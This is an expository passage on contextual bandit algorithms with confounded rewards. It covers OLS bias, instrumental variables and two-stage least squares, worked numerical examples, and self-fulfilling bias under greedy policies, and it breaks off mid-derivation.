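# Bandit algorithms with confounded rewards: adding instrumental variables to greedy and upper-confidence-bound policies

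## Contextual bandits, correlated errors and instruments

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm receives features that describe the situation, picks one of several actions (called arms, after the levers of slot machines) and observes the reward of that action only. Over many rounds it should learn which arm gives the highest rewards for which features. News sites use such algorithms to recommend articles, and researchers have applied them to advertising, mobile health and clinical trials. The algorithms usually learn by linear regression of rewards on features.

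Regression gives misleading coefficients when features are correlated with unrecorded causes of the reward. Economists call such features endogenous, and their standard remedy is an instrumental variable, which shifts the feature and has no other connection with the reward. Instruments have been used in bandits only fairly recently. Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, credit a 2018 paper by Nathan Kallus as the first such study. Bandits are a difficult setting partly because the algorithm also selects which data to collect, so an error in its estimates can affect the data it collects later.

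### The linear contextual bandit

*Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) uses the example of a website that recommends news articles. When a reader arrives, the site has some information about them, such as their age, location, browsing history and the time of the visit. The algorithm picks an article, and the site records whether the reader opened it or how long they spent on it. The site cannot observe what the reader would have done with a different article.

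Formally, there are T rounds and K arms. In round t the algorithm observes a feature vector vₜ, picks an arm aₜ and receives the reward

Rₜ = vₜ'αᵢ + εₜ, if aₜ = i.

The vector αᵢ holds the unknown coefficients of arm i, and vₜ'αᵢ is the sum of the features weighted by those coefficients. The features usually include a constant, which gives each arm its own baseline. The last term, εₜ, is the shock, which captures everything that affects the reward apart from the features and the arm. In this version of the model, the shock is the same whichever arm the algorithm picks, so it cancels when comparing arms in the same round, and the best arm is the one with the largest vₜ'αᵢ.

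The usual yardstick is regret, the expected reward lost compared with an "oracle" policy that uses the true coefficients:

Regret(T) = Σₜ E[ maxᵢ vₜ'αᵢ − vₜ'α(aₜ) ],

where α(aₜ) stands for the coefficients of the arm picked in round t. Some regret is unavoidable, since the algorithm starts out ignorant, so most theoretical results concern how fast it grows. If regret grows in proportion to T (linear regret), the algorithm goes on losing the same amount per round forever. If it grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), the average loss per round goes to zero. The differences between rates are large in practice. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies linear regret by 1,000 and regret of order √T by about 32, but regret of order log T only doubles.

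### The greedy and UCB rules

Suppose an algorithm has pulled arm i a number of times. Stack the features from those rounds as the rows of a matrix Vᵢ and the rewards in a vector Rᵢ. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard linear regression estimate, is then

α̂ᵢ = (Vᵢ'Vᵢ)⁻¹ Vᵢ'Rᵢ.

A greedy policy takes these estimates at face value and picks

aₜ = argmaxᵢ vₜ'α̂ᵢ.

The greedy policy then updates its estimate for the arm it picked and leaves the others unchanged, so an arm with a few unlucky early rewards may never be tried again. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show that the policy can still achieve logarithmic regret without deliberate exploration when there are two arms and the features vary enough that each arm keeps receiving informative rounds, whatever the current estimates. They also cite a test by other researchers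 on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy policy beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Without enough variety in the features, the policy can settle on a wrong policy in some fraction of runs and suffer linear regret.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) policy guards against this by adding an allowance for uncertainty. The best-known linear version is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed at Yahoo. Its rule is

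aₜ = argmaxᵢ { vₜ'α̂ᵢ + κ √(vₜ'Aᵢ⁻¹vₜ) }, with Aᵢ = Vᵢ'Vᵢ + I.

Here I is the identity matrix. LinUCB also uses Aᵢ in place of Vᵢ'Vᵢ to compute α̂ᵢ, which keeps the estimate stable when data are few. The square root is large when arm i has been chosen in few rounds with features like the current ones, and it shrinks as such rounds accumulate. An arm can therefore be chosen either because its estimated reward is high or because the estimate is uncertain. The constant κ scales this uncertainty term. In the paper's derivation, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ when κ = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), or about 2.4 for 95% confidence, though smaller values may work better in practice. On a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, the algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the features.

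### Why the standard analysis needs exogenous features

Both rules depend on α̂ᵢ approaching αᵢ. Substituting the reward equation into the OLS formula gives the estimation error directly:

α̂ᵢ − αᵢ = (Vᵢ'Vᵢ)⁻¹ Vᵢ'εᵢ,

where εᵢ stacks the shocks from the rounds in which the algorithm pulled arm i. Everything turns on Vᵢ'εᵢ, the sum of features times shocks.

The usual regression argument, that this sum averages out over independent observations, does not apply to bandit data, because past rewards influence which arm the algorithm pulls and hence which rounds enter the regression. Bastani and colleagues instead consider the rounds one at a time. Before the reward arrives, the past, the current features and the choice of arm are all fixed. If the shock has mean zero given all of these, so does each new term in the sum, even though the choice was adaptive. The terms therefore form a martingale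 difference sequence, whose sum grows roughly like √t. If the features vary enough, Vᵢ'Vᵢ grows like t, so the estimation error shrinks like 1/√t.

UCB policies need a similar condition for their confidence bounds. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) assume that the noise has mean zero and light tails given the past, including the features of the option just chosen. They then derive a bound on the sum of features times noise that holds in all rounds at once, which an algorithm needs if it uses its confidence bounds to make every choice.

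Both cases rely on exogeneity, E[ε | v] = 0, which means that the average shock is zero whatever the features are. If this assumption fails, the terms in the sum no longer have mean zero and the error need not vanish. A UCB policy does not detect the failure, because its allowance depends only on the features seen so far. The allowance keeps shrinking as rounds accumulate, even though the estimate may be converging to the wrong value. Picking arms at random does not solve the problem either, because it removes the dependence between the arm and the shock but not the dependence between the feature and the shock.

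### Where the correlation comes from

The most familiar source is an omitted variable. In the news example of Li, Luo and Zhang, the site has data on readers' ages but not their free time. Suppose that older readers have more free time, and that people with free time click on more articles. A regression of clicks on age will then attribute to age clicks that are due to free time. A 2022 version of the same paper, *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, gives a second example, in which high consumer sentiment both brings older visitors to a website and makes visitors more likely to click on its banners. *Self-fulfilling Bandits* also criticizes the online learning literature, written mostly by computer scientists, for typically assuming that the model was correct and ignoring such problems.

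Strategic behaviour can produce the same correlation. *Causal Bandits* (Zhang, Chen and Singh, 2022) considers a platform that recommends products whose prices the sellers set. A seller who expects strong demand may raise the price in advance. The platform observes high prices alongside high sales but not the seller's expectation, so it tends to underestimate how much high prices deter buyers.

Measurement error is less intuitive, because pure noise in a feature looks harmless. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, show why it is not. Let the reward depend on a true feature x through R = θx + η, while the algorithm observes only x̃ = x + e. Rewriting the reward in terms of the observed feature gives

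R = θx̃ + (η − θe).

The error e now appears in both the feature and the shock, so the two are correlated. In the simplest case the estimate shrinks towards zero, which is called attenuation. If half the variance of the reading is noise, the OLS estimate is half the true effect. The motivating case is Sense2Stop, a mobile health study for people trying to quit smoking, where the feature is whether someone is physiologically stressed and the algorithm has only a prediction of this from sensor data.

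If the measurement error does not fade over time, standard bandit algorithms generally fail to achieve sublinear regret in this setting. That paper's remedy uses the known or estimated variance of the error and needs no instrument. It requires some care, because the textbook correction stops working once the algorithm picks arms using the noisy reading. Better coefficient estimates can also help only so much, because an algorithm that knew θ exactly would still have to choose arms using x̃.

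### OLS bias and the instrumental remedy

With a single feature v plus a constant, the size of the problem is easy to write down. In a large sample in which the choice of arm plays no part, the OLS slope converges to

Cov[v, R] / Var[v] = α + Cov[v, ε] / Var[v].

The second term is the OLS bias. It has the same sign as the correlation between feature and shock, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. In a bandit, the data for an arm come only from the rounds in which the algorithm picked it, so the covariance and variance are taken over those rounds, and the bias can depend on the policy. Li, Luo and Zhang call the long-run error self-fulfilling bias when the data that a policy generates confirm the estimate it is based on.

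The target is the structural coefficient α, the effect of the feature on the reward with the shock held fixed. An instrument z helps to recover it if it meets the three conditions that Zhang and colleagues take from the econometrics literature:

- z is uncorrelated with the shock;
- z is correlated with the endogenous feature;
- z has no direct effect on the reward, so that any influence runs through the feature.

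The first and third conditions overlap, because a direct effect of z would in practice be part of the shock. One can check the second condition in the data, but the other two need an argument about how the data were generated, because the shock is unobserved.

Della Vecchia and Basu give an example in which an analyst regresses food sales on price and finds that a one-unit increase in price lowers sales by one unit. Then a city holds a festival, restaurants raise their prices knowing that people will come anyway, and the estimated effect weakens to −0.5. The festival is an omitted variable that affects both price and sales. The cost of raw materials also affects prices but is unrelated to the festival, and using it as an instrument brings the estimate back to −1.01.

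The usual way to apply an instrument is two-stage least squares (2SLS). The first stage regresses the features on the instruments and keeps the predicted features. The second regresses the reward on those predictions. In matrix form, with the instruments as the columns of Z,

V̂ = PV, where P = Z(Z'Z)⁻¹Z',

α̂(2SLS) = (V̂'V̂)⁻¹ V̂'R = (V'PV)⁻¹ V'PR.

Exogenous features, including the constant, appear in Z as their own instruments. Z must have at least as many columns as V; otherwise, the predictions do not contain enough separate variation to identify every coefficient.

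Substituting the reward equation again gives the 2SLS error, (V̂'V̂)⁻¹V̂'ε, which is the OLS expression with predicted features in place of the actual ones. The predictions are combinations of the instruments, which are uncorrelated with the shock, so the error goes to zero as the sample grows. In a finite sample, the error does not average exactly zero, because the first stage is itself estimated from confounded data. 2SLS also loses precision because it uses only the variation in the features that comes from the instruments. If that variation is small, the estimate will be noisy.

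This reasoning treats the sample as given. In a bandit, one can run 2SLS separately on each arm's rounds, or run a single regression on all rounds with the features multiplied by indicators of the chosen arm (joint 2SLS). The two methods can give different estimates.

### A four-case example

For example, let z be 0 or 1 and let u be −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally likely. The feature is d = 2z + u, the shock is ε = u and the reward is R = d + ε, so the structural coefficient on d is 1. The algorithm observes z, d and R but not u. For now, it has a single arm and pulls it in every round, so all four cases appear in the data in equal numbers.

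| z | u | Feature d | Shock ε | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 3 | +1 | 4 |

The feature d and the reward R both have mean 1. The deviations of d from its mean are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and those of R are −3, 1, −1 and 3. The covariance of d and R is (6 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 3, and the variance of d is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. The OLS slope is therefore 3/2 = 1.5, which is 50% larger than the true effect of 1. The bias formula gives the same excess, since the covariance of d and ε is 1 and dividing it by the variance of d gives 1/2.

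Now use the instrument. It is valid by construction, since u averages zero at both values of z, and z enters the reward only through d. When z = 0, the average reward is (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 and the average feature is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. When z = 1, both averages are 2. Switching the instrument on therefore raises the feature by 2 and the reward by 2, and the ratio is

(2 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1,

which is the true value. 2SLS arrives at the same number by a slightly longer route. The first stage predicts d as 2z, that is 0 in the first two cases and 2 in the last two, and the regression of R on these predictions has slope 1. In this example the instrument accounts for half the variance of d, and 2SLS leaves the other half unused.

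The OLS line, R = −0.5 + 1.5d, gives −2, 1 and 4 at the three possible values of d, which are exactly the average rewards at those values. No forecast of the reward from d alone could be better. The slope of 1.5 is wrong only as an estimate of how much the reward would change if d rose by one unit and u stayed the same.

### The margin condition and the logarithmic lower bound

How low can regret go when the features are exogenous? The answer depends on how often the algorithm faces a close call. If two arms are nearly equally good for many of the contexts that arrive, even accurate estimates will often pick the wrong one. The margin condition limits how common such contexts are. In the form that Li, Luo and Zhang use, there is a constant L such that

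Pr( |v'(αᵢ − αⱼ)| ≤ c ) ≤ Lc

for every c > 0 and every pair of different arms. Halving the gap between the arms must at least halve this upper limit on how often contexts that close can occur. The condition holds, for instance, if there are finitely many possible contexts and no exact ties. It fails if contexts pile up too densely around the point where the arms are equal.

A rough calculation shows why regret is logarithmic. After t rounds, good estimates have errors of order 1/√t. A greedy choice then picks the wrong arm only when the gap between the arms is smaller than that, which the margin condition limits to a probability of order 1/√t. Each such mistake loses the gap, which is at most of order 1/√t. Expected regret in round t is therefore of order 1/t, and summing over T rounds gives regret of order log T. Without the margin condition, regret can grow as fast as √T, as Bastani and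 colleagues note, citing earlier bounds.

In *A Linear Response Bandit Problem*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2013) prove both halves of the result for two arms, with normally distributed noise that is independent of the features. Their policy is mostly greedy but samples each arm at prescribed times, spaced further and further apart, to keep updating both estimates. Under the margin condition and some conditions on how much the features vary, its worst-case regret grows no faster than log T. The number of wrong choices can grow much faster, like √T, but most of them lose little reward because the arms are nearly equal. In simulations with 2 to 12 features, average regret rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, with a slope of about 11 for 2 features and 85 for 12.

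They also prove that no policy can do better in general. For any policy that uses only past observations and the current features, worst-case regret over this class of problems is at least a constant times σ² log T for large enough T, where σ² is the noise variance. A policy may still do better on a particular easy problem.

This lower bound also applies to confounded bandits because, as Li, Luo and Zhang point out, the exogenous problem is a special case of the confounded one. A method for endogenous features therefore cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log T, however good its instruments.

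## Does the correlation lead to wrong choices?

A biased coefficient harms a bandit only if it changes which arm the algorithm picks. That depends on how the shock affects the arms, how the features are generated and what the estimates are used for. In one common case, an algorithm using ordinary regression picks the right arms despite its wrong coefficients, and in another it picks better arms than it would with the true coefficients.

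The comparison involves two quantities. The structural value of arm i is v'αᵢ, which leaves the shock at its overall average of zero. The predictive value, E[R | v, i], is the average reward the algorithm would get by pulling arm i in rounds with features v. They satisfy

E[R | v, i] = v'αᵢ + E[ε | v, i],

where the last term is the average shock that comes with arm i when the features are v. If the features are exogenous, this term is zero and the two values coincide.

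### When every arm receives the same shock

In the model of Li and colleagues, every arm receives the same shock. The algorithm picks the arm using only current features and past data, so once the features are known, its choice reveals nothing more about the current shock. The last term is then E[ε | v] for every arm, and it drops out of any comparison:

E[R | v, i] − E[R | v, j] = v'(αᵢ − αⱼ).

The arm with the highest predictive value also has the highest structural value. The model and its regret formula come from Li and colleagues, and the consequences below follow from them by algebra.

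Suppose the average shock is linear in the features, E[ε | v] = v'b. The predictive value of arm i is then v'(αᵢ + b), and an OLS regression on that arm's rounds converges to αᵢ + b, provided the rounds contain enough variation. Every arm's coefficient vector is off by the same b, so the ranking of the arms is correct. The rest of the shock, ε − v'b, has mean zero given the features, as the standard analysis requires. The logarithmic regret bound of Bastani and colleagues therefore holds for the shifted coefficients, under the same conditions on the features and noise. Instruments would correct the coefficients without improving the long-run choices.

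The four-case example has this property. The average shock is −1 at d = −1, 0 at d = 1 and +1 at d = 3, so E[ε | d] = (d − 1)/2. We can add a second arm with reward 2 + ε and let the algorithm try both arms at random for long enough to estimate each by OLS.

| Feature d | Structural values (arm 1, arm 2) | OLS predictions (arm 1, arm 2) | Arm 1 minus arm 2, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, 2 | −2, 1 | −3 |
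| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | +1 |

Both OLS slopes are too high by 0.5, and both rules pick arm 1 only at d = 3.

Li and colleagues write that an algorithm with inconsistent coefficient estimates will generally suffer linear regret. The case above is an exception, and it is not unusual. As they point out, the average shock is linear whenever the feature and the shock are jointly normal. They support their general claim by citing a 2019 study of dynamic pricing, a problem where the learner sets the feature. The structural coefficient does matter in that problem, as shown below.

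The result depends on linearity. Let v be uniform between −1 and 1, let the shock ε have mean v² − 1/3 given v, and let the rewards be −v/2 + ε for arm 1 and v/2 + ε for arm 2. Arm 2 is better when v is positive, and arm 1 is better when v is negative. Suppose the algorithm wrongly uses arm 1 for positive v and arm 2 for negative v. For positive v, v² rises with v, and the OLS line for arm 1 is v/2 − 1/2. For negative v, v² falls as v increases, and the OLS line for arm 2 is −v/2 − 1/2. These estimates favour arm 1 for positive v and arm 2 for negative v, so the algorithm keeps choosing the wrong arm in every round and loses 1/2 per round on average.

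The problem here is that the two regressions use different parts of the feature range. In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, Guo and Xu (2026) make the general point that if the reward model is wrong, an unweighted regression on one arm's rounds generally depends on the policy that collected them. They weight each round by the inverse of the probability with which the algorithm chose its arm, so that the weighted rounds represent the full population of contexts. With a shared shock, this weighting also restores the ranking of the arms. The weighted regression for arm i converges to αᵢ + b with b = E[vv']⁻¹E[vε], which is the same for all arms whatever the shape of E[ε | v]. Unweighted OLS converges to the same limit on rounds in which the algorithm picked arms at random, without regard to the features.

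The remedy requires some exploration. If an algorithm picks arms at random for n rounds and then commits to the resulting OLS ranking, its squared estimation error is of order 1/n. Under the margin condition, its expected regret in each later round is also of order 1/n. Total regret over T rounds is then of order n + T/n, or √T if n = √T. This is worse than logarithmic regret but still sublinear, and the algorithm requires no instrument.

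The cancellation also requires all arms to face the same feature vector, with separate coefficients for each arm. Many bandit models instead give each arm its own features and use a common coefficient vector. Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*, construct an example of this kind in which OLS fails. The true coefficients are (0, 1). In even rounds, the arms have features (1, 1) and (1, 1/3) and the shared shock is −1. In odd rounds, both arms have features (1, 0) and the shock is +1. The shock is low when the second feature is high, so OLS gives that feature a negative coefficient, whatever mix of arms the algorithm has tried. This bias does not cancel when the arms are compared, because they differ in the second feature in even rounds. The algorithm therefore chooses the worse arm and loses 2/3 in each of those rounds.

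### A safe arm with a known value

The structural and OLS rules can also disagree when one arm has a known value that the algorithm does not estimate. Suppose we add a safe arm worth 3.5 to the four-case example, where the risky arm's reward is d + ε. At d = −1 and d = 1, the safe arm is clearly better. At d = 3, the risky arm has a structural value of 3 but an OLS prediction of 4, so the structural rule chooses the safe arm and the OLS rule chooses the risky one.

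If the shock comes only with the risky arm, OLS is right. That arm's average reward at d = 3 is 4, because a high d signals a positive shock. The structural rule picks the safe arm and loses 0.5. Since d = 3 occurs in a quarter of rounds, the average loss is 0.125 per round, and more data will not reduce it because the coefficient is already correct.

If both arms receive the shock, 3.5 is the safe arm's average over all rounds. At d = 3 the safe arm yields 4.5 and the risky arm yields 4, so the structural rule is right. A learner who compares 3.5 with the OLS prediction of 4 picks the risky arm and again loses 0.125 per round. The error comes from comparing an average over all rounds with a forecast for d = 3. If the learner also regressed the safe arm's rewards on d, the result would be 3 + 0.5d, or 4.5 at d = 3, and the learner would choose correctly.

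An example in Li and colleagues has the same structure, with a known safe reward, an OLS slope for the risky arm and a shock that affects both. So part of the loss in that example depends on the learner choosing not to estimate the safe arm.

A learner who does not know where the shock goes can find out by trying both arms at random when d = 3. The arms' average rewards are 4 and 3.5 in one version and 4 and 4.5 in the other. If only the risky arm receives the shock, the instrument can also serve as an ordinary predictor. In the four-case example, u = d − 2z, so the risky reward is 2d − 2z, and an algorithm that sees both d and z can predict it exactly.

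Measurement error is a natural source of arm-specific shocks, since each arm's shock includes the error multiplied by that arm's coefficient. If the true feature and the error are independent and normal, with mean zero and constant variances, the attenuated OLS slope gives the best forecast of each arm's reward from the noisy reading. An algorithm that has only that reading should use the OLS slope to choose an arm, because using the true slope would give too much weight to noise.

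### Which quantity to estimate

The same reasoning extends to situations in which features change or the learner controls them.

| Situation | Target |
|---|---|
| Every arm receives the same shock | Either, if the learner treats all arms alike; only differences between arms matter |
| The shock is specific to an arm, and features arrive as before | Predictive |
| Other people set the feature, and their behaviour may change | Predictive while behaviour is stable, structural if the change breaks the link between feature and shock |
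| The learner sets the feature | Structural |
| The learner makes recommendations that people may ignore | Predictive value of the recommendation if the advice will stay optional; structural effect of the treatment if someone will assign it directly |
| The coefficient itself is the object of interest | Structural |

In the third row's case, the conclusion about the safe arm can reverse. Suppose only the risky arm receives the shock, and the people who set d stop responding to u and respond instead to something unrelated that has the same distribution. The risky arm's average reward at d = 3 is now 3. An OLS rule trained on the old data still predicts 4 and loses 0.5, the same amount the structural rule lost before the change. Because the OLS rule keeps pulling the risky arm at d = 3, new data will gradually correct it after a single change, but the loss recurs if behaviour keeps shifting.

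People may also change a feature because of the rule that uses it. Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, consider a university that scores applicants by a formula. Applicants work on whatever the formula rewards, and their backgrounds affect both their test scores and their later grades. If the university varies the formula independently of those backgrounds, the formula is an instrument, because it changes the applicants' features and affects their grades only through those features. On partly simulated data in which SAT scores had no effect on college grades, OLS estimated that they did, and 2SLS avoided the error. The university can use the structural coefficients to choose a formula that encourages applicants to do what improves their grades. Harris and colleagues note that the method would fail in an earlier model, where applicants can also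 change unrecorded attributes that affect the outcome.

When the learner sets the feature, its value no longer signals anything about the shock. Setting d to 3 in the four-case example yields 3 on average, not 4. The food-price example of Della Vecchia and Basu illustrates the difference. Someone who only wants to forecast sales from the prices that restaurants post should use the slope of −0.5, festival effect included. A restaurant owner deciding whether to raise the price needs the slope of −1. (Della Vecchia and Basu measure the accuracy of coefficients and of predictions by two separate kinds of regret.)

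Historical data are especially risky because someone else set the feature when the data were collected. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise sharply in the holiday season. An algorithm trained on these records may learn that higher prices always increase sales. Fuel prices could serve as an instrument, much as the cost of raw materials does for food.

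A learner who controls the price can also create the instrument. According to *Localized exploration in contextual dynamic pricing achieves dimension-free regret* (2024), earlier pricing studies added random perturbations to prices partly to create instruments. Sometimes the learner controls only part of the price. *From Confounding to Learning* (2025) studies one such case, the service fees that third-party platforms charge. If buyers care only about the total price, a fee that varies independently of demand can act as an instrument for it.

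When the learner makes recommendations, the right choice depends on what it will control in future. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an example in which each of two treatments suits half the patients, and only the clinician can tell which treatment suits a given patient. Advice that leaves the decision to the clinician has value 1, while assigning everyone the same treatment has value 1/2.

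In the last row, no policy needs to depend on the answer. Guo and Xu mention a study of how negative mood affects whether patients take their medication. A short survey measures mood only roughly, but the scientists want to know the effect of mood itself, not of the survey score.

### Stable coefficients and accurate forecasts

Economists and bandit researchers tend to start from different rows of this table. Economists usually want coefficients that remain valid after a policy changes or a market reacts. Bandit researchers usually assume that contexts will keep arriving in the same way, in which case the most accurate estimate of E[R | v, i] is the right basis for a decision. Some don't model the reward and instead compare the algorithm with a large class of decision rules. These methods, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call agnostic, are robust to confounding, but their regret bounds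 usually grow with the number of arms, and many require solving computationally hard problems.

Structural coefficients predict less accurately than OLS in a stable environment. In the four-case example, predicting R by the structural value d has a mean squared error of 1, against 0.5 for the OLS line. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes the general trade-off. OLS is the best linear predictor if nothing changes. Structural coefficients minimise the worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily strong, but real changes are seldom that strong.

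Their method, anchor regression, covers the ground in between. It splits the prediction error into a part that the exogenous variables (the anchors) explain and a part that they do not, and gives the explained part a weight γ. With z as the anchor in the four-case example, the slope b minimises

(2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², so that b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ).

Anchor regression gives the OLS slope of 1.5 when the weight γ is 1 and a slope of 1.25 when γ is 3, and the slope approaches the 2SLS value of 1 as γ grows. Larger weights protect against larger shifts of the kind the anchor produces. This holds even if the anchor affects the outcome directly and is therefore not a valid instrument, although the method then cannot recover the structural coefficients. Anchor regression minimises prediction error on a fixed dataset rather than regret, so it does not by itself determine how a bandit should explore.

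### Removing a shared shock by randomising

If only the differences between arms matter, an algorithm can try to estimate those directly and ignore the rest. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) develops such a method for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk. How much someone walks without a prompt depends on their habits, the weather and much else, and can change abruptly. The effect of a prompt may be much simpler. The paper therefore leaves this baseline unrestricted and assumes only that the prompt's effect is linear in the features.

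Suppose that the app sends a prompt with probability π. The algorithm multiplies the reward by 1 − π if it sent one and by −π if it did not. On average, this gives

π(1 − π) × (reward with prompt − reward without prompt).

The baseline enters once with weight π(1 − π) and once with weight −π(1 − π), so it cancels, however complicated it is. The method requires π to stay away from 0 and 1, which suits an app that should neither overwhelm users nor stop contacting them. For d features, regret relative to the best policy under the same restriction is bounded by order d²√T, up to logarithmic factors. *RoME* (2023) extends the approach in mobile health, with a regret bound that depends on the complexity of the treatment effect but not on that of the baseline.

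Krishnamurthy and colleagues removed the restriction on the probabilities. They called the problem a semiparametric contextual bandit because one part of the reward is linear and the other has no fixed form. Even an adversary who knows the whole history may choose the shared term, as long as it is fixed before the algorithm draws its arm. Their estimator subtracts the average features under the algorithm's arm probabilities from the chosen arm's features, then regresses rewards on the difference. The shared term is uncorrelated with this difference because the randomness comes from the algorithm.

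The estimator is useless for a policy that does not randomise, because the difference is always zero. In the worst case, no other estimator works for such a policy either. An adversary who can predict the arm can set the shared term so that every observed reward is zero, and the algorithm never learns which of two arms is better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the regret is then at least T/2. Ordinary greedy and UCB rules are deterministic. The independent shocks in the model of Li and colleagues are much less harmful, and a greedy policy can handle them when the average shock is linear.

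Their own algorithm, BOSE, discards arms that its estimates show to be inferior and randomises among the others. With two arms, it flips a fair coin until it can rule one out for the current context. Its regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, about the same as the best bound for linear bandits with many arms and no confounding. In simulations with ten features and two arms, BOSE did worst of five algorithms when rewards were purely linear. When the researchers added a shared confounder, BOSE's performance hardly changed, while its competitors did much worse than before.

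Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether the dependence on d could be improved when there are few arms. Kim, Kim and Oh (2025), in *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits*, showed that it can for arms with fixed features, achieving regret of order √(dT log K) up to further logarithmic factors. They also proved the first logarithmic regret bound for this class of problems, which applies when the best arm beats the second-best by a fixed margin.

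Instruments can provide more than these methods, which recover only differences between arms. In the news example, where each article has its own coefficients, these methods identify αᵢ − αⱼ but neither vector separately, because anything common to all the articles could equally belong to the shared term. The differences are enough for a site that only has to choose between articles. But an analyst who wants to know how age affects the readership of a single article needs that article's own vector, and randomising the articles is not enough to identify it.

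## How an algorithm's own choices confirm a wrong estimate

When the average shock is a nonlinear function of the features, an arm's regression depends on the rounds in which the algorithm chose that arm, and those choices depend on earlier regressions. Suppose a news site now recommends sports articles only to readers aged 60 and above, and so learns about sports articles only from them. As Li and colleagues point out, the site will keep this rule if a regression on those readers implies that 60 is the right cutoff, even if a different cutoff would attract more clicks.

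### A safe arm and a risky arm

Li and colleagues study this feedback in an example with one feature, v, and two arms. The safe arm is worth c, which the learner knows. The risky arm is worth αv, where α is positive and unknown. Both arms also receive the shock ε, which is correlated with v. A learner who knew α would choose the risky arm whenever v > c/α.

The learner instead estimates α by OLS, using the rounds in which it chose the risky arm, and follows the greedy rule. Suppose the estimates settle at some positive value a. The learner then chooses the risky arm when av > c, or v > c/a, so in the long run the regression contains only rounds with v above c/a. The OLS slope in those rounds is the true coefficient plus the OLS bias among them. Since this slope must equal a,

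a = α + Cov[v, ε | v > c/a] / Var[v | v > c/a].

The estimate appears on both sides of the equation, because it determines which rounds enter the regression. A solution is called a fixed point: acting on the estimate a produces data whose regression slope is again a. The self-fulfilling bias is a − α. (In the 2022 version of the paper, Li and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for the part of a − α that exceeds the ordinary OLS bias.)

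Self-fulfilling bias differs from a better-known bias in bandit data, which occurs even when the features are exogenous. An arm with unlucky early rewards gets fewer pulls, so its low average goes uncorrected, while an arm with lucky early rewards gets more pulls, which bring its average back down towards its true mean. Sample means therefore tend to be too low, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) gives the size of this bias for stable algorithms. With exogenous features, this bias disappears as an arm accumulates pulls, but self-fulfilling bias remains however often the algorithm chooses the risky arm.

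A related paper, *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021), describes similar feedback in problems where the learner's decisions also affect future states. In its example, a manager overestimates the benefit of incentive payments and raises them, which affects the data for the next analysis. The paper calls the error this feedback adds "reinforcement bias" and compares it to the multiplier effect in macroeconomics.

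### Endogeneity spillover

Let I equal 1 when the learner chooses the risky arm and 0 otherwise. The rewards of both arms then fit into one equation:

R = c + αvI − cI + ε.

If the learner chose arms by coin flip, the arm choice I would be unrelated to the shock ε, and vI would be the only endogenous variable. Under the greedy rule, I depends on v, which is correlated with ε, so I becomes correlated with ε too. Li and colleagues call this endogeneity spillover.

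Spillover changes the estimated slope only if the average shock is nonlinear in v. The rule selects rounds by v alone, so if the average shock is linear in v with slope k, the OLS slope is off by k whatever the cutoff. The fixed-point equation then has the single solution a = α + k, which is also the OLS limit on all rounds. If the average shock is curved, its slope varies across the range of v, so the bias depends on the cutoff.

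### One problem with three fixed points

Li and colleagues set c = 1 and α = 15, draw v uniformly between 0 and 1, and make the shock a cubic function of v plus standard normal noise. They choose the cubic so that the fixed points are 2, 5 and 10. Solving their formulas for its coefficients gives approximately

E[ε | v] = −14.33 + 115.33v − 213.33v² + 111.11v³.

The average shock is about −14.3 at v = 0, rises to 4.8 near v = 0.39, falls to −2.3 near v = 0.89 and ends at −1.2. Confounding is very strong in this example because these shocks are large relative to the risky arm's structural value, which only ranges from 0 to 15.

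To find the fixed points, write b for the cutoff 1/a. Among rounds with v above b, the OLS slope from regressing v² on v is 1 + b, and the slope from regressing v³ on v is 0.3(3 + 4b + 3b²). Weighting these by the coefficients of the cubic and adding 15 + 115.33 for the terms linear in v gives 17 − 80b + 100b². The condition for a fixed point becomes

a = F(a), where F(a) = 17 − 80/a + 100/a².

Multiplying by a² and rearranging gives

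a³ − 17a² + 80a − 100 = (a − 2)(a − 5)(a − 10) = 0.

OLS on all rounds corresponds to b = 0 and gives 17, which is 2 above the true value of 15 because of ordinary confounding. The greedy learner's fixed points, by contrast, are all well below 15.

The true value, a = 15, is not a fixed point. If the learner started there and used the optimal cutoff of 1/15, the regression on the resulting data would give F(15), or about 12.1. Acting on the OLS value of 17 would give about 12.6. In both cases the new data would move the estimate down towards 10.

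### Which fixed point the learner reaches

Li and colleagues simulated 500 runs of the greedy policy, and most of the estimates ended near 2 or 10. The slope of F suggests why they avoided 5. When a regression already contains t rounds, one more round changes the estimate by an amount of order 1/t. On average, the change is towards F(a), the slope that the current rule would produce. In the long run the estimate therefore approximately follows

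da/dτ = F(a) − a,

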